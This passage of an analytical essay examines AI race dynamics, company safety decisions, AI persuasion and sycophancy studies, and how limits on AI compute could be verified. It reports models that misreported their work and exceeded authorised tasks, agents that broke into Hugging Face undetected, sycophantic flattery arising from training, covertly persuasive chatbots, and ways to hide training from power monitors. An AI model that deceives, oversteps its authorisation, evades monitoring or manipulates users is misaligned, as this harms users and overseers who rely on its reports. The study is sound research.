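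These economists reach different conclusions about how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Anthropic's claim that it can lead other companies towards better practices depends on how strongly rivals respond and whether they believe Anthropic will stay cautious once caution becomes expensive.

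### What the models leave out

These theorists assume that a developer benefits from going faster or taking less care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result.

Liability makes carelessness expensive even for the developer that wins the race, because victims can sue. It should work fairly well for moderate harms, such as a coding agent wiping a customer's records, but it works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

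Customers can also reward care. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that invents the results of its own work, so a company that tests more may sell more. But customers can punish only the faults they notice, and they have less reason to care about harm to other people. They also can't judge how today's training methods will work on a much more capable model.

Most of the simpler models also leave out repeated play, which Fudenberg and Koh include. Repeated play matters here because companies release several AI models a year and have reputations to protect.

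In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table near the start. "Shared upside" means a larger reward when both hold back (the 3), and "shared downside" means a worse result when both race (the 1). "Low exposure" means losing less by holding back alone (the 0), and "low advantage" means gaining less by racing alone (the 5).

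Governments and companies can change some of these numbers. Compulsory insurance, for example, could make racing less profitable, while a customer that promised to buy only from developers meeting a common safety standard would reduce what a developer loses by being careful. Askell and colleagues also think some of the conflict comes from mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests are more opposed than they are. If so, correcting those beliefs might make developers more willing to cooperate without any new law.

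### What people do in simulated races

The longest record of people playing out an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing two states and two technology companies. Each turn, they divided their research effort between kinds of AI and chose up to two policy actions, from treaties to cyberattacks. They could keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

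Teams playing companies generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Espionage was common, and players found it hard to trust agreements to slow down. When one side was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

The games are useful for showing what might go wrong, but they are weak evidence about how often it would. The three facilitators who supplied the observations had designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players were already working on AI or training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Such players know the subject better than most people,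 but they also know how stories about AI races usually go. There were also no matching games without a race for comparison.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants online, and each participant acted for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

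Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, but they exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would have a 90% chance of winning the whole prize and a 10% chance of losing everything. That player could expect about 99 units, which makes Unsafe tempting. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7.

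The main analysis covered 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the opening round. The figure was 56% both for people facing a maximum risk of 60% and for those facing 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would be more careful at the higher risk. People's choices in a separate gambling task also didn't predict who would take risks in the race. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often (64% of the time).

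People responded much more clearly to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis this pattern could easily have been due to chance. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both patterns need to be tested again on new players.

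A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people careless. Unsafe choices paid more in every round, so people might have made many of them even without a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han review older experiments on contests, which address the question more directly because some varied the competition itself. People often took more risk when the winner got a larger share of the rewards or when they were unlikely to win, although the results depended on the details.

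Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same race. The models' choices varied widely, and some changed when the researchers described the game in different words. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected earnings. In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models more reckless. The researchers warn against reading their results as evidence of strategy, and the results are even weaker evidence of what a company's managers would do.

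### What companies have done under pressure

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework it uses to manage its most dangerous models. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that this line had drawn criticism. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

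Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved similarly, taking more risks after an opponent did. The clause, which reserves the right to relax a rule, is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but OpenAI may never use that right.

Critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing safety test reports late. That month, twelve former employees told a court that OpenAI would have more reason to cut corners if it completed a planned corporate restructuring. Their concern was separate from competition, because a company owned by impatient investors might rush even if it had no rivals.

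In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that authoritarian countries would not stop developing AI, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition influenced the decision.

In November, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

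Anthropic's defence rests on Amodei's argument that a company at the frontier can improve the practices of other developers. It can also point to its training delay that autumn, which no commitment required. Critics can fairly reply that a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company chooses. A binding commitment is meant to restrain a company even when it has strong reasons to break it, which is also when competition is most likely to matter.

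OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that competition does not make AI developers less careful. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security. The company also extended its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks. Axios wrote that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

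On 28 September OpenAI went further and shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety always involved a trade-off and the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

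Competition does not always override caution, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI gave up relatively little by doing so. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a strong new product, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Paying customers would also have noticed the shelved model's faults. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so competition for customers may have been a reason to hold it back. A harder test would be whether a developer held back a model that pleased its users but endangered other people.

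OpenAI also says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. This fits the idea that competition is pushing companies to move faster than they would like. In the UChicago Harris summary, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Market leaders may also want to hold back newcomers, so a company's support for regulation doesn't reveal its motive.

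### Separating competition from other causes

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to attribute a particular failure to competition. Before the attack, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools, and it did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Competition gives a company a reason to skip monitoring that uses a lot of compute, but a company without rivals might also skip it to save money, or because nobody there expected the models to escape.

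It is equally hard to tell why OpenAI became more careful afterwards. The attack had embarrassed it, and its tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, just over a week before OpenAI announced its slower pace. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its safety practices fitted new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI had strong competitors throughout this period, so other pressures can evidently outweigh competition for a while. But we can't tell from this how careful OpenAI would have been without rivals.

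The public record is also selective. Companies announce delays that make them look responsible, but seldom disclose skipped tests. Leaks and complaints from former employees are biased the other way, because people rarely report tests that went ahead as planned.

Better evidence would come from comparing the same company's behaviour when a rival is close and when it isn't. For each model, researchers would need to know how much testing the developer planned, how much it carried out, how long outside testers had, how much compute and staff time went into safety, and which failed tests managers overruled. The plans matter because a simple model may need less testing than a dangerous one, regardless of competition.

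Unexpected launches by rivals would then provide a test. Suppose that OpenAI, after its code red over Gemini 3, shortened the tests planned for models already in training, while a developer that sold to different customers kept to its schedule. Competition would be a likely cause. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern after a dozen launches would be hard to explain any other way.

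Amodei's proposed waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successor could provide another test of whether competition makes developers less careful, because no company would fall behind its competitors by using that time for safety work. If companies increased their safety work well beyond what the law required, that would suggest that fear of falling behind had previously held them back. If they did no more than before, cost or indifference would better explain why they hadn't done more.

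The outside auditors that companies have agreed to admit could collect much of this information. But without a common method, one auditor might count the days of testing while another recorded only whether the model passed. Researchers could compare companies only if the auditors all kept the same records, even when a launch was late.

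## How far does competition for attention and belief shape AI?

Leo XIV lists cognitive competition alongside military and economic competition in paragraph 110 of his encyclical, but he doesn't define it. The term could mean a race for the AI systems that reason best, companies' rivalry for people's attention and trust, or governments' efforts to shape what populations believe.

The paragraph's wording best fits the race for capable systems, since it mentions more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. But armies and companies want those anyway, so on that reading "cognitive" would add little to "military" and "economic". Some of Leo's other concerns make more sense if they are about belief. He objects to a few people determining an AI system's morality, and he wants to restore AI to the many cultures that will live with it. Companies and governments both compete for influence over belief,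 and they affect AI in quite different ways.

### How approval turns into flattery

Developers partly train chatbots on people's approval. They show raters two answers to the same message, record which one each rater prefers, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then reward the chatbot for answers that this model scores highly. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer praises the idea, and the other points out that the friend has no lease. If raters prefer praise even slightly more often across thousands of similar examples, training makes the chatbot more likely to give it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

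In preference data from Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people liked, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Training models on human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. One team found it in models before any such training, although the result did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

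OpenAI unintentionally gave the clearest demonstration when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some testers had said the model seemed slightly off. But users in a trial liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to launch, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

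A company without rivals could have made the same mistake, because ratings are easy to collect. Competition makes it harder to overrule a test in which users prefer the new version. It may also have helped to correct the error, since users complained at once and could switch to a rival. They are less likely to complain about milder flattery, because few people can tell that advice they enjoyed was too kind. Milder flattery seems to be common. *Locating Sycophancy* cites a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

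The incentive is strongest for companion products, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, because the companies selling them have a strong reason to make it hard to leave. The evidence of harm is mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial that assigned people to different conditions of chatbot use. The assigned condition made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one and found the effect in its title, which gives some reason to doubt that companions will help lonely people return to socialising.

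*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. Talking to its sycophantic chatbot made the average participant's choices less polarised. Perhaps even flattering answers contain points people hadn't considered.

### Governments and the contest for belief

Military writers have their own terms for the contest for belief. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which plans the alliance's future forces, uses "cognitive warfare" for activities that influence, protect or disrupt how people think, to gain an advantage over an adversary. Persuading a population that no report of any battle can be trusted would be closer to what these writers fear than spreading a lie about one battle, as old-fashioned propaganda does. Chinese military writers use "cognitive domain operations" for attempts to influence the perceptions, decisions and will to fight of an opponent's leaders, troops and public,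 in peacetime as well as in war. Some of the Chinese writers hope AI will profile audiences and write messages to suit each one.

Both concepts include defence, which creates a version of the security dilemma. A team that studies how foreign propaganda affects its own country's citizens also learns how to write propaganda, and a rival can't easily tell whether the work is meant for defence or attack.

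The known operations have been much less impressive than the doctrine. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A network probably based in China, which OpenAI exposed in June 2025, did the same. More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is only his impression.

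*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented prominent politicians, mostly with fake video or audio. These cases show what people make with AI, but they are weak evidence of how many viewers believed it.

These records are probably biased towards failed operations. OpenAI can catch operators who use ChatGPT, but not those who run an open-weight model on their own machines. An operation whose accounts passed as ordinary citizens might also never appear in a report.

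Governments have shaped AI more directly at home. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Developers have to build such rules into their products, whereas foreign propagandists mostly use existing models.

### AI against expert persuaders

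The operations' poor record is not because AI is bad at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuaded others in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the change in agreement beyond that of a control group, who chatted about something non-political.

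| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human persuader was reliably better than the AI.

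The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

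In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI by 21p.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months.

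### Twenty-one points or one

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had a normal chatbot, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. (In standard deviations, a finer measure, the open conversation had about ten times the effect.)

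Everyone who took part in the open conversation discussed the policy throughout. The covert chatbot could argue about it only when people brought it up, and people mostly ask chatbots about other things. It also had to keep its arguments inconspicuous, so it presumably couldn't make as many claims as the AI did against the debaters. The effect of its arguments may also have faded, because one made in the second week had six weeks to wear off by the end.

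Another experiment suggests that a biased AI can change people's views even when they know about the bias. In the study, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with the help of a deliberately biased AI. Their views moved towards the AI's, and warnings about the bias didn't prevent this, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. The influence was subtle, and participants couldn't choose their topic.

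Political campaigns first have to get voters' attention. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but this was again among people who had agreed to take part. In the American midterms of November 2026, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. At that rate, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a full conversation that moved support by 21 points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This is a useful saving, but most of the expense of finding and reaching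 people remains.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that the midterm results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements are a conventional form of persuasion even when AI makes them.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. That seems right for campaigns and foreign propagandists, but it is less reassuring about the companies that own the chatbots, because they already have the users. If a company could covertly move 100,000 users by 1 point, it would change about 1,000 minds, nearly three times as many as the campaign in the example above. It would also seriously risk exposure for a small effect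 on one issue. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that when both sides of an argument use the same few models, power goes to the suppliers, who decide which positions those models will argue for. Leo's complaint about technical power and the right to govern applies especially strongly here.

Commercial competition for attention shapes what people believe more than propagandists do, because persuasion depends on exposure, and whoever attracts the users gets that exposure.

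### What restraint could mean

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban doesn't clearly cover most of what the persuasion experiments measured. Simon distinguishes manipulation, which relies on deception, from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. By this distinction, a chatbot that makes 37 accurate claims in a quarter of an hour is persuading people, even if it picks only claims that support one side.

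Manipulation is also hard to measure. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. When the researchers told the model to manipulate, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used such tactics in 8.8% of its responses and still changed some people's beliefs. How often the model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a regulator who counted manipulative sentences could approve the more harmful of two systems.

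Disclosure rules usually make a chatbot identify itself as a machine, but it may be more useful to disclose that it is trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a machine label had little effect, while telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested. However, only honest operators would display such a warning, and *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable reduction in influence when researchers gave a similar one to people who believed conspiracy theories. The results may differ because a warning makes people discount facts they think were chosen to support one side, which would matter more for a policy question than for a theory that the facts contradict.

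A California rule aimed at engagement requires companion chatbots to remind children to take a break at least every three hours. Because the rule binds every competitor, no company loses users to a rival by obeying it. The same reasoning would support a limit on training with users' ratings, although outsiders could not easily check whether a company complied.

Social media platforms can remove fake accounts and require new users to prove they are people. These measures limit propagandists' reach, which is their main weakness, and they work whichever model wrote the posts. They also make anonymous speech harder, which harms dissidents in countries where governments hunt them.

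A pledge between states would be much harder to enforce. Suppose the United States and China promised not to use AI covertly to influence each other's public. A breach would mostly be text that looks like the opinions of private citizens. Investigators would have to show that a machine wrote it and that the other government, rather than a contractor or an enthusiast, was behind it. Proving this might require them to reveal how their own spies found out. The two governments would also disagree about what they had promised, since Beijing could describe what Washington calls journalism as interference.

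A promise not to slant public chatbots would be somewhat easier to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question many times in different words. Testers could still miss a slant that appeared only for certain users or only in the week before an election. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued only when its subject came up naturally, so testers would have to imitate months of ordinary conversation to be reasonably sure of detecting a similar chatbot.

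## Can limits on dual-use AI be checked?

Anyone can question a public chatbot, so outsiders can at least begin to check a promise about how it behaves. But most proposed limits on AI concern things that governments and companies keep hidden, such as the software in a drone or the work a data centre is doing. A country can check whether a rival is keeping to those limits only if the rival allows inspections or the country can learn enough without them.

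### Two tests for a technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who proposed the AI cartel, consider two properties of any technology that states might want to limit. Distinguishability is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how many different jobs it does in the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspection has to be close, and the more widely the technology is used, the more unrelated secrets inspection exposes.

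They applied these tests to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Battleships were easy to recognise because no merchant ship carried such heavy guns and armour. The naval powers could therefore agree limits in 1922 and check them with their own intelligence services, without inspecting one another's shipyards.

Nuclear technology has the opposite characteristics. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and outsiders often can't tell which it is doing. States have accepted inspectors anyway, because nuclear plants are largely separate from the military and the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

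Anti-satellite weapons failed both tests. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites were widely used by the armed forces and businesses. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks ended without an agreement.

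AI as a whole also fails both tests, so Vaynman and Volpe put it in their "dead zone". But a treaty need not cover AI as a whole. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to restrict how others use technologies in the dead zone, since actions are easier to see than capabilities. The drawback is that a state discovers a violation only after the damage is done.

### The price of looking

Arms races are expensive, and a state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to defeat the inspected country.

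After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany.

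Their model makes the detection side of this trade-off fairly precise. Suppose that a state that cheats has a chance *q* of completing a new weapon before anyone responds, and that inspectors have a chance *d* of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The deal collapses in either case. If we ignore the lower value of later rewards, the state has no reason to cheat as long as

[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × value of the deal ≥ *q* × value of the weapon − cost of the attempt.

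With invented values of 0.2 for *q*, 10 for the deal, 30 for the weapon and 1 for the attempt, the right side is 5, so inspectors need about a 38% chance of catching each attempt. If the weapon is worth 60 instead, the right side rises to 11 and even certain detection is not enough. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy are assuming something like the second case.

Inspections also can't be so thorough that what inspectors learn makes an attack attractive. If they would have to be that thorough to catch 38% of attempts, no level of inspection works. This problem is unusually severe for AI because an inspector could take the whole model by copying its weights, which isn't possible with a nuclear reactor.

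One solution is for inspectors to check only one fact. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the Soviet SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. They point out that no comparable instrument can detect whether an AI system will do harm.

### Six restraints compared

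The table below applies both tests to six possible limits. The ratings are judgements, and better methods of confidential checking could improve some of them.

| Restraint | Could outsiders recognise a breach? | What might checking expose? | Prospects for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous targeting of people | Rarely, because the same drone can run different software | Targeting code and the weaknesses of sensors | Poor in advance, partial after a strike |
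| Human control of nuclear launch | No | Command systems, which are among a state's closest secrets | Poor, though cheating brings little benefit |
| Cap on training compute | Often for very large runs, seldom for small ones | Model designs, data and code | Fair at large sites |
| Registration of large chip clusters | Usually, above about 10,000 chips | The location and size of data centres | The best of the six |
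| Limits on what deployed models may do | Often for public models, seldom for private ones | Little for public models, but weights and secret uses for others | Fair for public models only |
| Ban on specific tests or attacks | Often, though not always who was responsible | Intelligence sources | Fair, but only after the event |

No government is likely to let foreigners examine its nuclear launch system, even though nuclear weapons have few uses and inspecting them should therefore reveal little about the rest of the country's forces. A rival that understood how launch orders travel could try to block them in a first strike.

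Registration exposes much less, but a register of data centres also gives governments a list of targets, which matters if they are threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

A ban on behaviour could be modest. For example, two countries could agree not to practise drone-swarm attacks within 50 kilometres of their border. Radar could detect a large exercise without anyone examining the drones' software.

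### Finding the chips

Treaty drafters prefer to target compute because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling. Few companies can make those chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Monitors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new specialised chip.

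A chip registry would record who owned each chip and where it was. No international registry exists, but public information already shows who owns most frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. It matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000.

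The United States may soon require part of what a registry needs. The Chip Security Act would require companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last of the senior lawmakers whose approval the act needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

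The usual way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip that had been moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

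This method has reached the prototype stage. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would need much more research. It also argues that a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

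A location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. The bill also wouldn't give anyone a way to stop the computation, because its text rules out requiring a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill (*The Chip Security Act*). The bill would do nothing about chips that Huawei makes and uses in China.

Unregistered chips have to be found by other means, chiefly satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that can practically be detected at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. One program for recognising data centres in these images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. This is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could also hide a larger site, for example in the grounds of an aluminium smelter, which uses so much power day and night that the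 data centre would not stand out on an electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if their owners are trying to conceal them.

### Checking what the chips do

Many treaty drafts would let a known data centre run existing models but not train new ones above a limit, so inspectors would have to tell these activities apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others depend on people: whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in these checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but they expect a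 determined cheat could get round the technical methods for now.

Power sensors have improved quickly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the cable supplying one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip answered requests or was idle. A program learned the current patterns of this permitted work and flagged anything different. Kimpson then tried to hide AI training in five ways, such as switching rapidly between training and permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within a day's recordings, usually within about three seconds.

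The prototype has been built and tested, but only at a small scale. The model on the chip had 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a frontier model. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The method also depends on a sample that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the method completely failed to detect one kind of hidden training and gave inspectors no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the sample recordings closely.

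Kimpson also cites two earlier studies from 2026 in which programs learned from examples of both training and permitted work. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but detection fell to 43% against one unfamiliar disguise. Power readings are better at revealing the kind of work than the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings only weakly constrain estimates of how much hidden computation an operator could be doing.

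Inspectors can also check a developer's records of its training runs. The developer saves snapshots of the model as it learns and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the snapshot. The inspectors later pick stretches of the training at random, repeat each from its starting snapshot and see whether they reach the next one. If 5% of the stretches were fake and every fake failed the test, checking 60 randomly chosen stretches would expose the fraud about 95% of the time. The inspectors could repeat the training on computers that both sides guard, so that no one can remove a copy of the model.

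Working versions of such records exist for limited tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that records the further training of existing models, which makes that training take 11 to 36% longer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept that produces signed records, but only for small jobs such as sorting images. A record can show that the declared training happened as described, but not that the developer did no other training elsewhere.

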